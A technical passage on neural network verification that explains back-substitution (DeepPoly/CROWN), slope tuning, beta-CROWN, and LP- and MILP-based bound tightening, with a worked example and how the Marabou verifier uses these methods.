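With slope 1, the lower line allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. DeepPoly then records l as the output's lower bound instead of 0, because its correctness proof requires the numeric bounds to cover everything the lines allow. A solver that stores its numeric bounds separately from the lines can still use 0 as the lower bound.

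The method works for any activation function that two lines can enclose between its input bounds, not only ReLU. Zhang et al. derive such lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan.

### Back-substitution

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use CROWN to prove that a network is robust without revealing its weights, and they describe the algorithm as an alternation of two steps. To find an upper bound for a neuron:

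1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the post-activation values in the previous layer, plus a constant. This is exact.
2. Replace each post-activation value by a line in its pre-activation value. Use the upper line if its coefficient is positive and the lower line if its coefficient is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For a fixed ReLU both lines coincide and the replacement is exact.
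3. Replace each pre-activation value by its definition in terms of the layer before, and collect terms. This is also exact.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Concretize, which means turning the expression into a number. Inputs with positive coefficients take their upper bounds and inputs with negative coefficients take their lower bounds.

To compute a lower bound, the algorithm reverses the choices in steps 2 and 5. The lines in step 2 depend on numeric bounds for the earlier neurons, so the algorithm handles the layers from first to last and runs a separate backward pass for each.

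In the running example, the upper bound for c comes out as follows:

- c = a⁺ + b⁺ − p⁺
- c ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) − p
- c ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 − (x1 + 1) = 1

Both inputs cancel, leaving the constant upper bound c ≤ 1. For the lower bound, slope 0 on a and b gives c ≥ −x1 − 1 and slope 1 gives c ≥ x1 − 1, and both expressions have a minimum of −2. DeepPoly therefore puts c in [−2, 1] and y in [0, 1], whereas intervals and symbolic intervals both gave [−2, 4] for c and [0, 4] for y. The DeepPoly bounds prove UNSAT for any query that requires y > 1, but not for y ≥ 0.5.

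Substituting further back can give a tighter bound, even though every relaxed ReLU makes the expression looser. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* that this is because the solver concretizes the looser expression over a more exact region. In the example, the first line above gives 4 when concretized with the bounds of a⁺, b⁺ and p⁺, and the second also gives 4 when concretized with the bounds of a, b and p. Only the third line accounts for all three neurons sharing the same inputs.

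A variant that needs less computation runs forwards. It uses the same two lines per ReLU but immediately rewrites each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs and passes them to the next layer. With a single hidden layer before c, this also gives c ≤ 1. The two methods can give different bounds in deeper networks. Suppose a second hidden layer contained two neurons, e and f, that both computed a⁺ + 1, and a later neuron computed e⁺ − f⁺, which is always 0. The forward method combines the upper bound on e, a/2 + 2, with the lower bound on f, which is 1 if the slope is 0. This bounds the difference by a/2 + 1, which is at most 2. Back-substitution reaches (a⁺ + 1) − (a⁺ + 1) before it relaxes a⁺, so the terms cancel and the bound is exact.

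The bound from back-substitution is still loose in the running example, where the true maximum of c is 0. The upper line for a is exact only at a = −2 and a = 2, and likewise for b. But |a| + |b| never exceeds 2 in the input square, so a and b cannot both be at an end of their ranges, and the two lines together overestimate a⁺ + b⁺ by at least 1 at every input. Zelazny and colleagues' method, DeepMIP, uses a mixed-integer program to measure errors of this kind and subtracts them from the bound.

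### Tuning the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, not only the two edges of the triangle. With the same slope α on a and b, the lower bound for c is

c ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − (x1 + 1) = (2α − 1)x1 − 1,

with a minimum of −1 − |2α − 1|. This is −2 at α = 0, rises to −1 at α = 0.5, and falls back to −2 at α = 1. A slope of 0.5 removes x1 from the expression and gives the exact minimum of c. This also helps at the next ReLU. With c in [−2, 1], the upper line for y passes through 2/3 at c = 0, and with c in [−1, 1] it passes through 1/2.

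The smallest-area rule cannot find this slope because it treats each ReLU separately, while the best slope depends on the rest of the expression. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, giving it a slope of u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here. But the smallest-area rule generally does better. On two large networks, Zhang and colleagues used it to certify robustness to input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

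Since no fixed rule is always best, α-CROWN optimizes the slopes. As LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, the procedure starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the output bound, and takes a gradient step on all the slopes to tighten it. It then resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint and repeats. The result is sound whenever the process stops, because each intermediate set of slopes is valid.

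The slopes of the lower lines can also affect upper bounds, since step 2 uses the lower line wherever a coefficient is negative. The best slopes for lower and upper bounds usually differ, so LeCates and Wu optimize the slopes separately for each. In the running example, the only negative coefficient in the upper bound of c belongs to p⁺, whose ReLU is fixed, so no choice of slopes can bring that bound below 1.

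### What back-substitution costs

Take a network with L layers of n neurons each. Moving one neuron's expression back through one layer means multiplying a row of n coefficients by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. For all n neurons in a layer this comes to n³. The expressions for layer k have to pass back through k − 1 earlier layers, so the total is

n³ · (0 + 1 + … + (L − 1)) = n³ · L(L − 1)/2,

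or about L²n³/2. Interval propagation uses each weight once, which takes about Ln² multiplications. Both counts are for one direction and double when the solver computes lower and upper bounds.

For a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each, back-substitution takes about Ln/2 times as many multiplications as interval propagation. In an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that is about 2 million multiplications compared with about 15,000. Back-substitution is still fast. Zhang's team certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, including a search over perturbation sizes that repeated the whole analysis several times.

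Most implementations avoid part of this work. If interval propagation has already fixed a ReLU, its two lines are exact and do not depend on its numeric bounds, so the solver can skip the backward pass for that neuron. CROWN-IBP skips more by using interval bounds for all hidden neurons and running a single backward pass from the output. For one output, this takes only about Ln² multiplications, but the relaxations are looser.

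Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, save work during the backward pass. After each step, a neuron's expression refers to some intermediate layer. The forward method has already produced bounds for that layer in terms of the inputs, so inserting them gives a quick numeric bound. If this bound fixes the neuron's ReLU as active or inactive, the algorithm stops back-substituting its expression. In their worked example, one neuron is the sum of two ReLU outputs, and the quick bound shows that the sum is never negative, so its ReLU is active. The output bounds are as tight as with full back-substitution, because a fixed ReLU is represented exactly.

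The check itself takes time. An ordinary step multiplies the expressions by a matrix as wide as the previous layer, while the check multiplies them by a matrix whose width is the number of inputs. The check is therefore fast for queries with few inputs, such as one that only varies an image's brightness. A heuristic first uses numeric bounds to estimate how many neurons the check would fix, and runs the check only if it is expected to save more time than it takes.

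The measured effect depends strongly on the size of the input region:

| Network and perturbation | Change in runtime, larger regions | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO, brightness | −4% | −51% |
| ResNet18, brightness | −2% | −39% |
| ResNet34, brightness | −1% | −35% |
| CIFAR-10 network, bias fields | +10% to +18% | −16% |

Large regions leave most ReLUs unfixed, so the checks can drop little. On the two smaller networks, the gain also disappears for very small regions, probably because the forward method has already fixed almost every ReLU. Without the heuristic, the method never saved time on ResNet34 and saved at most 9% on ResNet18.

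Kouvaros and colleagues also added the method to Venus, a complete verifier, where it reduced runtime by up to 16.5% on the CIFAR-10 network. On ResNet18 with the smallest region, they report a saving of 27%, but the runtimes they list give 25%. The savings were smaller where many queries timed out, since those queries add the same time limit to both totals.

### DeepPoly inside Marabou

DeepPoly requires the network's layer structure, so Marabou can run it only if the Network-level Reasoner can reconstruct the layers from the constraints. The reconstruction works even when no network file exists. For example, Wu and colleagues hand-encoded a query about Decima, a job scheduler based on a graph neural network, as separate constraints. Marabou recovered a feed-forward network with connections that skip layers, and could then analyse it like any other network.

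DeepPoly is the default among Marabou's seven network-level analyses and one of the three that need no external LP solver. It runs whenever the search reaches a new state, using the bounds that hold there. The solver then passes any tighter bounds directly back to the search, where simplex and the row and ReLU rules can use them. It passes back only the numeric bounds and does not add the linear expressions behind them to the tableau as new rows.

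In the running example, the two kinds of reasoning complement each other. DeepPoly propagates bounds forward from the inputs and does not use the requirement that c ≥ 0.5. After a split on a, its upper bound on c is still 1 in both branches. A verifier using DeepPoly alone would have to split on b in each branch, for three splits in total.

When the row and ReLU rules run first, two splits are enough. In the branch where a is inactive, these rules fix b as active. No unfixed ReLU then remains below c, so DeepPoly computes c = −x2 − 1 without any relaxation. This is at most 0, so the branch closes immediately. The row and ReLU rules alone needed several rounds of small improvements to close it. In the branch where a is active, a split on b gives c = x1 − 1 or c = x2 − 1, and both are at most 0.

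### What a split loses

When Marabou splits on a, the only change in DeepPoly's input is a bound on a. In the active branch, the lower bound of a rises from −2 to 0, so step 2 can use a⁺ = a exactly. But a ≥ 0 also means that x1 + x2 ≥ 0, which excludes half of the input square, and step 5 still concretizes over the whole square.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two neurons that match a and b: bound propagation puts x + y in [−2, 2] and cannot use a split that makes x − y non-negative. The range is still exact here, since the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy the split. The bound becomes loose one layer later, in the branch where a and b are both active. Back-substitution there gives c = x1 − 1 and a lower bound of −2, reached at x1 = −1. But a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 together imply x1 ≥ 0, so the true minimum is −1.

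Their method, β-CROWN, brings the split back into the expression. Since a and b are non-negative in this branch, subtracting any non-negative multiples of them from a lower bound leaves it valid:

c ≥ x1 − 1 − β₁(x1 + x2) − β₂(x1 − x2)

With β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, the x1 and x2 terms cancel and the bound is −1, the exact value. The bound is sound for any allowed multipliers, as it is for any allowed slopes, so β-CROWN tunes both by gradient steps. With the best multipliers, the bound can match that of a linear program that includes the splits. Wang's team report that their verifier, running on GPUs, was up to a thousand times faster than earlier verifiers that solved such programs.

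Without the multipliers, bound propagation can also miss that a branch is empty. Suppose the example had another neuron, d = −x1 − 0.5, and the search had made a, b and d active. Each has a non-empty range on its own, but d ≥ 0 requires x1 ≤ −0.5, while a and b together require x1 ≥ 0. A verifier based only on bound propagation would keep exploring this branch, and could even fail to reach an answer after fixing every ReLU. This cannot happen in Marabou, because a, b and d are variables in the tableau and simplex enforces their bounds together with the equations. In this example, the row rules are enough to find the contradiction. They derive x1 ≤ −0.5 from d, then x2 ≥ 0.5 from a, and then b ≤ −1, which contradicts b ≥ 0. In a simplex-based solver, omitting the multipliers therefore leads only to weaker bounds and the extra splits they cause.

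### Luna

DeepPoly in Marabou uses fixed slopes, while the strongest implementations of α-CROWN have been in Python, which is awkward to call from a C++ solver. LeCates and Wu therefore wrote Luna, a C++ library that verifiers such as Marabou can link to directly. Luna computes interval, DeepPoly/CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, on a CPU or a GPU, for networks that may contain convolutions and skip connections. Its integration into Marabou is still in progress, and it cannot yet produce proofs of its bounds.

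Luna gives each backward pass its own slopes, so a ReLU can have one slope when Luna bounds a hidden neuron and another when it bounds the output. Luna tunes all the slopes together, but only to tighten the output bounds. A tuning step may therefore loosen the bounds of a hidden neuron, which could leave more ReLUs unfixed and loosen the bounds in later layers. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest bounds found so far for each hidden neuron.

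LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind α,β-CROWN, on 11 of the 16 benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition. Both ran 20 rounds of slope tuning. These are some of the average times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1.41 | 6.19 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| SAT ReLU | 0.51 | 5.13 | 2.67 | 8.92 |
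| CIFAR-100 | 44.88 | 136.59 | 13.32 | 25.37 |

On the CPU, Luna finished analyzing 1,974 of 2,004 instances within 300 seconds, compared with 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. On the GPU, both finished all of them. Their bounds were nearly the same. On the CPU, Luna's were tighter on average for five benchmarks, equal for four, and looser for two by at most 0.22%.

Much of the difference on small networks is start-up time, which LeCates and Wu measured separately at 0.53 seconds for Luna and about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. Subtracting it leaves roughly 0.9 seconds for Luna and 1.4 for auto_LiRPA on ACAS Xu on the CPU, and almost nothing for either tool on SAT ReLU. A solver that keeps the library loaded starts it only once, so Luna's advantage within a search would be smaller than in the table. The CIFAR-100 results better reflect the speed of the analysis itself, with Luna about three times as fast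 on the CPU and twice as fast on the GPU.

Even 0.9 seconds is a long time if the solver repeats the analysis at every search state. At that rate, analyzing 1.5 million states would take more than two weeks, and Reluplex needed about that many splits for one ACAS Xu property. Tuning the slopes would have to eliminate a large share of the splits to save time overall, unless the solver tunes them only at selected states or with fewer rounds.

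## Tightening a neuron with linear programs

Back-substitution must use a single lower line for each unfixed ReLU, although the triangle relaxation has two lower edges. A linear program can keep both. Its constraints are the edges of every triangle, the layer equations and the input box, and the solver finds a neuron's smallest and largest values subject to all of them.

### The program for one neuron

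To bound a pre-activation value z in layer k, the solver first minimizes z and then maximizes it, subject to:

- the lower and upper bound of every network input
- the linear equation of every neuron in layers 1 to k
- v⁺ = v and v ≥ 0 for every earlier ReLU that is fixed as active
- v⁺ = 0 and v ≤ 0 for every earlier ReLU that is fixed as inactive
- v⁺ ≥ 0, v⁺ ≥ v and v⁺ ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l) for every earlier unfixed ReLU, where l and u are the current bounds on its input v

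The values the real network computes always satisfy these constraints, so the minimum is a sound lower bound and the maximum is a sound upper bound.

Relaxing the exact MILP gives the same linear program. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) lets each 0–1 phase variable take any value between 0 and 1. For a single ReLU, eliminating that variable leaves exactly the triangle.

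The program can leave out layers after k, because they don't tighten the neuron's bounds unless they carry information from elsewhere. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, keep the whole network in the program so that known bounds on the output can also tighten the neuron's bounds, a form of backward analysis.

### The running example

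For c, the ReLU on p is active, so p⁺ = x1 + 1. The unfixed ReLU on a gives the constraints a⁺ ≥ 0, a⁺ ≥ a and a⁺ ≤ a/2 + 1, and the unfixed ReLU on b gives the same three with b in place of a.

The minimum of c is −1. Adding half of a⁺ ≥ 0 to half of a⁺ ≥ a gives a⁺ ≥ a/2, and likewise b⁺ ≥ b/2. Therefore

c ≥ (a + b)/2 − p⁺ = x1 − (x1 + 1) = −1,

and the input (0, 0) reaches this value. DeepPoly's bound of −2 comes from points that the LP excludes. With slope 0, it is reached at x1 = 1 with a⁺ = b⁺ = 0. But a + b = 2 there, so a⁺ ≥ a or b⁺ ≥ b must fail. With slope 1, it is reached at x1 = −1 with a⁺ + b⁺ = −2, which is impossible for two non-negative numbers.

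The maximum stays at 1 because it depends only on the upper edges for a⁺ and b⁺, which DeepPoly already uses. At the input (0, 0), the relaxation allows a⁺ = b⁺ = 1, which gives c = 1, but the real network computes c = −1.

The LP therefore bounds c to [−1, 1] and y to [0, 1], which does not show whether y can reach 0.5. The last column below gives the largest y that the triangle for y allows at c = 0, where the true value of y is 0.

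| Method | Bounds on c | Largest y at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, symbolic intervals | [−2, 4] | 4/3 |
| DeepPoly | [−2, 1] | 2/3 |
| LP | [−1, 1] | 1/2 |
| True range | [−1, 0] | 0 |

### Layer by layer

As in back-substitution, the solver works from the first hidden layer towards the output. It uses the new bounds from one layer to draw the triangles for the next.

If the solver bounded y without first tightening c, it would use the interval bounds [−2, 4] for c, and the upper edge of the triangle for y would be y ≤ 2(c + 2)/3. The constraints on a and b still imply c ≤ 1, so the LP would give y ≤ 2. Tightening c first changes only this triangle, replacing its upper edge with y ≤ (c + 1)/2, and the LP then gives y ≤ 1.

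Such differences accumulate in deeper networks. Plate and colleagues point out that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. LP bounds also lose some tightness at each layer, and a loose bound in an early layer loosens the bounds in all later layers.

A variant keeps each LP small by summarizing the earlier layers, so that the only variables are one layer's outputs. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose these outputs in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and minimize and maximize each neuron of the next layer over it. They intersect the resulting bounds with the interval bounds before moving on. However, placing each side of the polytope requires solving a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that takes more computation than an LP.

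### Slopes and duality

Tuning the slopes in the previous section also gave c ≥ −1, at a slope of 0.5. The LP derivation above uses the same line, which is the average of the two lower edges.

LP duality connects back-substitution to linear programming. Every LP has a dual, whose variables are weights on the original constraints. Weights that satisfy the dual's conditions combine those constraints into a valid bound, and the best weights give exactly the optimum of the original LP. Back-substitution chooses weights that satisfy these conditions. Suppose the solver is computing a lower bound and v⁺ has coefficient k > 0. Putting weight αk on v⁺ ≥ v and (1 − α)k on v⁺ ≥ 0 gives k·v⁺ ≥ αk·v, which is the lower line with slope α, multiplied by k. Choosing α therefore divides the weight k between the two constraints.

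*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) proves that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum, and shows that back-substitution is a greedy way of solving the dual. The best slopes can therefore match the LP if both methods use the same intermediate bounds and the relaxed earlier layers already imply those bounds. If a bound comes from a case split or a stronger method, the LP can use it directly, but slopes alone may not. For splits, β-CROWN adds multipliers that let back-substitution use the bound too.

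With fixed slopes, the LP can give a tighter bound than CROWN only because it includes the second lower edge. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) shows that if the LP has only the lines that CROWN uses, and CROWN uses the same lines when bounding every neuron, then CROWN's bound equals the LP's optimum.

A verifier can thus approach the same bound by solving LPs or by tuning slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that tuning for T rounds takes T full backward passes. Tuning may not find the best slopes, but the bound it gives is sound after every round. A method that solves the original LP directly has no such guarantee before it finishes, because a feasible point gives an upper bound on the minimum rather than a lower one.

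Neither approach can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the layer-by-layer LP. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to every method in their framework, which relaxes each ReLU separately between its bounds. They also prove that taking the dual of the exact problem, without relaxing the ReLUs first, leads to the same limit.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) attributes the remaining looseness to the box formed by the separate bounds on a layer's neurons, which contains points that no input produces. Over the box itself, the best slopes give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of ReLU outputs.

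The running example fits this explanation exactly. Since a⁺ = (a + |a|)/2 and b⁺ = (b + |b|)/2, the formula for c simplifies to

c = (|a| + |b|)/2 − 1.

The bounds on a and b describe the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], but the inputs produce only points in the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, which has half the square's area. c ranges from −1 to 1 over the square, which is exactly the LP's result, but only from −1 to 0 over the diamond. Tightening the bounds on a and b cannot help, because they are already exact. The solver has to split or use a constraint that relates the two neurons.

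### Counting and avoiding LPs

With two LPs per neuron, an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs needs up to 600 LPs. The LPs also grow with depth. Each LP for a neuron in the sixth hidden layer covers the 250 earlier ReLUs. It has 505 variables, which represent the inputs and the values before and after each ReLU, and up to 750 triangle inequalities.

As with back-substitution, solvers can skip these LPs for every neuron whose ReLU is already fixed. At the root of the search, they can also skip the first hidden layer, because interval bounds are exact for a linear layer applied directly to the network's inputs, as LeCates and Wu point out. This leaves at most 500 LPs for ACAS Xu. Below a split, the first layer may need LPs again, because the split also restricts the inputs.

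All LPs for one layer have the same constraints and differ only in what they minimize or maximize. The optimal point of one is therefore a valid starting point for the next, called a warm start, from which simplex may need only a few pivots. The LPs within a layer are also independent, so the solver can distribute them over many processors, but it must still process the layers in order. Each processor can then warm-start only from its own earlier LPs.

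If only the phase matters, the solver can stop before it reaches the optimum. When minimizing z, a dual method produces sound lower bounds that rise towards the minimum. Once a bound reaches 0, the ReLU is active and the solver can also skip the maximization. But if the solver finds a feasible point with z < 0, this LP cannot prove the ReLU active, and stopping there saves time but gives up a tighter triangle.

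Running sample inputs through the network can rule out LPs before the solver starts them. If a sample gives z > 0, no sound upper bound on z can be 0 or less, so maximizing z cannot fix the ReLU as inactive. If another sample gives z < 0, minimizing z cannot fix it as active. The solver skips both LPs if the samples include both signs. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou uses this technique, which the verifier NNV introduced.

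In the running example, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) give a = 1 and a = −1, so no LP can fix the ReLU on a. Both inputs give c = −0.5, so the solver would skip the minimization for c and run only the maximization. The maximization could still prove c inactive, but it returns 1. Skipping the minimization leaves the lower bound on c at DeepPoly's −2, so the triangle for y stays larger than it could be.

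The samples affect only which LPs the solver runs, so they cannot make a bound unsound. But after a case split, a sample from outside the branch could make the solver skip an LP that would have fixed a phase.

### LP tightening in Marabou

For LP-based tightening, Marabou calls an external solver instead of its native simplex engine. The solver for LP relaxation is Gurobi, according to the README in the *Marabou* repository. Users need a Gurobi licence, which is free for academics, and must compile Marabou with Gurobi support. The default DeepPoly analysis needs neither.

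A build with Gurobi can also use it instead of the native engine to solve the LPs inside the DeepSoI search. The README recommends this for the best performance. Any speed-up from switching to a Gurobi build may therefore come from faster search rather than tighter bounds.

### Measured tightness and time

The most detailed comparison of LP tightening with back-substitution is now history. In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested small image classifiers on the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. The share that a verifier fails to prove robust is an upper bound on this error. These are results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel:

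| Training and ε | Back-substitution | LP | MILP | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% | 10.16% |
| Normal, 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% | 20.43% |
| Adversarial examples, 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 16.25% |
| For easy verification, 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% |

The MILP solver had a one-hour time limit, and the lower bounds come from the counterexamples it found. In these four rows, the LP closes between 18% and 35% of the gap between back-substitution and the lower bound. It proves robustness for about an additional tenth of the test images in the first three rows, but for only one percentage point more with the network trained for easy verification. The back-substitution used fixed slopes, so tuned slopes would have narrowed the difference.

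A second experiment measured the largest perturbation each method could certify on ten images from each of two data sets. One method was a compromise that used back-substitution for the hidden neurons and LPs only for the outputs. On the MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified perturbations were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbations at which an attack succeeded, and neither LP method closed much of this gap.

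The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. For a network of 10,000 neurons, the team estimated that each image would require about 10,000 LPs at around 10 seconds each, or 28 hours on one node. Zhang's team had certified networks of that size by back-substitution in about a minute on one core. The LPs took longer to solve in wider and deeper networks, and for neurons in later layers.

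A simplex-based verifier could be faster than these times suggest. Salman's team used the open-source interior-point solver ECOS, which does not warm-start from the previous solution as simplex can, and their LPs did not take advantage of fixed ReLUs. However, *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that LP-based tightening gives stronger bounds and makes the subsequent optimization faster, but that its computation time scales badly with deep and large networks.

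## Tightening a neuron with mixed-integer programs

The LP cannot tighten the bound on c past 1 because the triangles allow a⁺ and b⁺ to both equal 1 at an input where the real network gives 0 for both. A mixed-integer program removes this slack by giving each unfixed ReLU a binary variable for its phase. The bounds are exact if the solver finishes, but each one may require an exponential search.

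### The big-M encoding

Take a ReLU with input v, output v⁺ and bounds l < 0 < u. The standard encoding adds a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- v⁺ ≥ 0
- v⁺ ≥ v
- v⁺ ≤ u·δ
- v⁺ ≤ v − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third inequality forces v⁺ to 0, and the second then gives v ≤ 0. The fourth becomes v⁺ ≤ v − l, which already holds because v ≥ l. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality gives v⁺ ≤ v, so v⁺ = v and v ≥ 0, while the third becomes v⁺ ≤ u, which also already holds. Each value of δ therefore enforces one of these two inequalities and makes the other redundant. The constants that do this, here u and −l, are traditionally called "big-M" constants, and they must be large enough not to exclude any value the neuron can take.

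Any sufficiently large constants make the encoding exact, but their size matters because a MILP solver starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the encoding into the triangle relaxation. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The two upper limits allow the largest output where they meet, at δ = (v − l)/(u − l), and that output, u·δ, is the upper edge of the triangle.

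Suppose the solver used −M and M as the bounds for both a and b in the running example. The upper edges would be (a + M)/2 and (b + M)/2, and the relaxation would allow c to reach M − 1, which is 1 for M = 2 and 9 for M = 10. The true maximum of c is the same in both cases, so the solver has a much larger gap to close by branching when M = 10.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured this effect on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. They replaced l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. The average time per image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds, and the number of search nodes rose from about 2 to 1,279. Most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, probably because the LPs for the hidden neurons used the same weakened relaxation.

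Even with the tightest l and u, the encoding does not use the fact that v is a weighted sum of neurons with their own bounds. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) give encodings with tighter relaxations.

### Two programs per neuron

To bound a pre-activation value z, the solver takes the LP from the previous section and replaces the triangle relaxation of every earlier unfixed ReLU with the big-M encoding. The feasible points then correspond exactly to the network's computations on the input region, so minimizing and maximizing z gives its exact range over that region.

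Unlike the LP's result, this range does not depend on how tight the earlier bounds are, as long as they are sound. Their tightness affects only the solving time, which is still a good reason to work from the first layer to the last. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this order gives each program the tightest possible constants.

Each program has a binary variable for every unfixed ReLU before the neuron. For a neuron close to the output, this includes almost all the unfixed ReLUs in the network, so bounding that one neuron can be as hard as answering the verification query. Solvers therefore often have to stop early, which is safe because branch and bound maintains a valid bound on the optimum throughout the search.

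Suppose the solver is maximizing z. It solves the relaxation, picks a δ with a fractional value, creates one subproblem with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1, and repeats. Along the way it keeps two numbers:

- the largest z at any point found so far that satisfies all the constraints, including the integer ones
- a ceiling, which is the largest value that z could still take according to that point and the relaxations of the open subproblems

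The true maximum lies between the best objective value found so far and the solver's upper bound. The upper bound starts at the LP bound and can only decrease, but never below the true maximum, so it is sound whenever the solver stops. The best value found may be too low, since an open subproblem may contain a larger one. A verifier that calls Gurobi with a time limit must therefore use the solver's bound on the objective, not the best value found.

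As in LP tightening, a solver that needs only the neuron's phase can stop even sooner. Here it can stop when the ceiling reaches 0 or when it finds a feasible point with z > 0.

### The exact range of c

The program for c has two binary variables, one for a and one for b, because p is already fixed. Minimizing c needs no branching because the real network reaches the LP's bound of −1.

For the maximum, the relaxation gives 1. Branching on the phase of a does not lower it:

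- With a active, the input (1, 1) gives a⁺ = 2, b = 0 and p⁺ = 2. The triangle for b allows b⁺ = 1, so c = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.
- With a inactive, the input (−1, −1) gives a⁺ = 0, b = 0 and p⁺ = 0. The triangle again allows b⁺ = 1, so c = 1.

Branching on b in each half gives the four linear cases from the section on tableau rows, each with a maximum of 0. The upper bound stays at 1 until the solver has finished all four cases, so stopping plain branch and bound earlier would give a bound no better than the LP's. Commercial solvers also tighten bounds and add inequalities at each node, which can shorten the search.

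The MILP therefore bounds c to [−1, 0], so its ReLU is inactive, y is always 0, and the query y ≥ 0.5 is UNSAT. The upper bound also follows without the MILP, because ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b = 2·x1, and none of these exceeds x1 + 1 = p⁺ when x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1].

Marabou would not have to split here, but only because the MILP solver did the splitting. Since c feeds directly into the output, bounding c exactly is the same problem as answering the query. Per-neuron MILPs are more useful in earlier layers, where the programs are smaller and each bound remains valid throughout the search.

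### Progressive tightening

Back-substitution and LP tightening can both skip neurons whose phase is already fixed. Tjeng and colleagues turned the same idea into a general procedure. It takes a list of bounding methods, ordered from fastest to slowest, and for each method in turn:

1. It computes an upper bound and keeps it if it is tighter than the current one. If the result is 0 or less, it stops.
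2. It does the same for the lower bound, and stops if the result is 0 or more.

Suppose the solver tries intervals first, then LP, then MILP. The neuron p needs only intervals. For c, intervals give [−2, 4] and LP narrows this to [−1, 1]. The first MILP then gives an upper bound of 0, which means the ReLU on c always outputs 0, so the solver doesn't need the second MILP to find the lower bound. The ReLUs on a and b stay unfixed, but these neurons are in the first layer, where Tjeng et al. skip LP and MILP because intervals are already exact.

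Their own experiments used only intervals and LPs for the hidden neurons and used the MILP only for the final query. On the digit classifier, going straight to LPs raised the average time for computing bounds from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds and left the number of search nodes unchanged. Computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of only the small region around the given one, raised the average time for the final MILP from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

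The number of unfixed ReLUs predicted solving time better than the size of the network did. Two classifiers with the same architecture but different training had an average of 121 and 546 unfixed ReLUs, and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image. The bounds also ruled out more of the wrong classes in the faster network, so the number of unfixed ReLUs may not explain the whole difference in time.

Bound tightening was part of this approach from early on. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017) reports that tightening bounds substantially reduced solution times, and *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) studies how much tightening is worth the computation it takes.

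### MILPs in Marabou

Marabou can use MILPs in two places. One is MILP-based tightening, a network-level analysis that, like LP-based tightening and iterative propagation, needs an external solver. The other is a MILP mode for the whole query, available in builds with Gurobi. In this mode, Marabou preprocesses the query, runs its network-level analysis, and then passes everything to Gurobi as a single program. The bounds from the analysis become the constants l and u in the encoding.

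Wu and colleagues added the mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different queries. Marabou's encoder represents piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU exactly, but it can only use a relaxation for other functions, such as the sigmoid.

### Fewer layers per program

One way to keep the programs small is to leave out the early layers. In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) include only the last H linear layers before the neuron. They replace the earlier layers with a box, given by the bounds on the inputs to the first included layer. This window of H layers then moves forward one layer at a time.

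Dropping constraints can only loosen a bound, so the result stays sound. For c, a horizon of 1 leaves only a⁺ + b⁺ − p⁺ over a box. This is interval propagation, and it gives a bound of 4. A horizon of 2 includes the whole network back to the inputs and gives a bound of 0.

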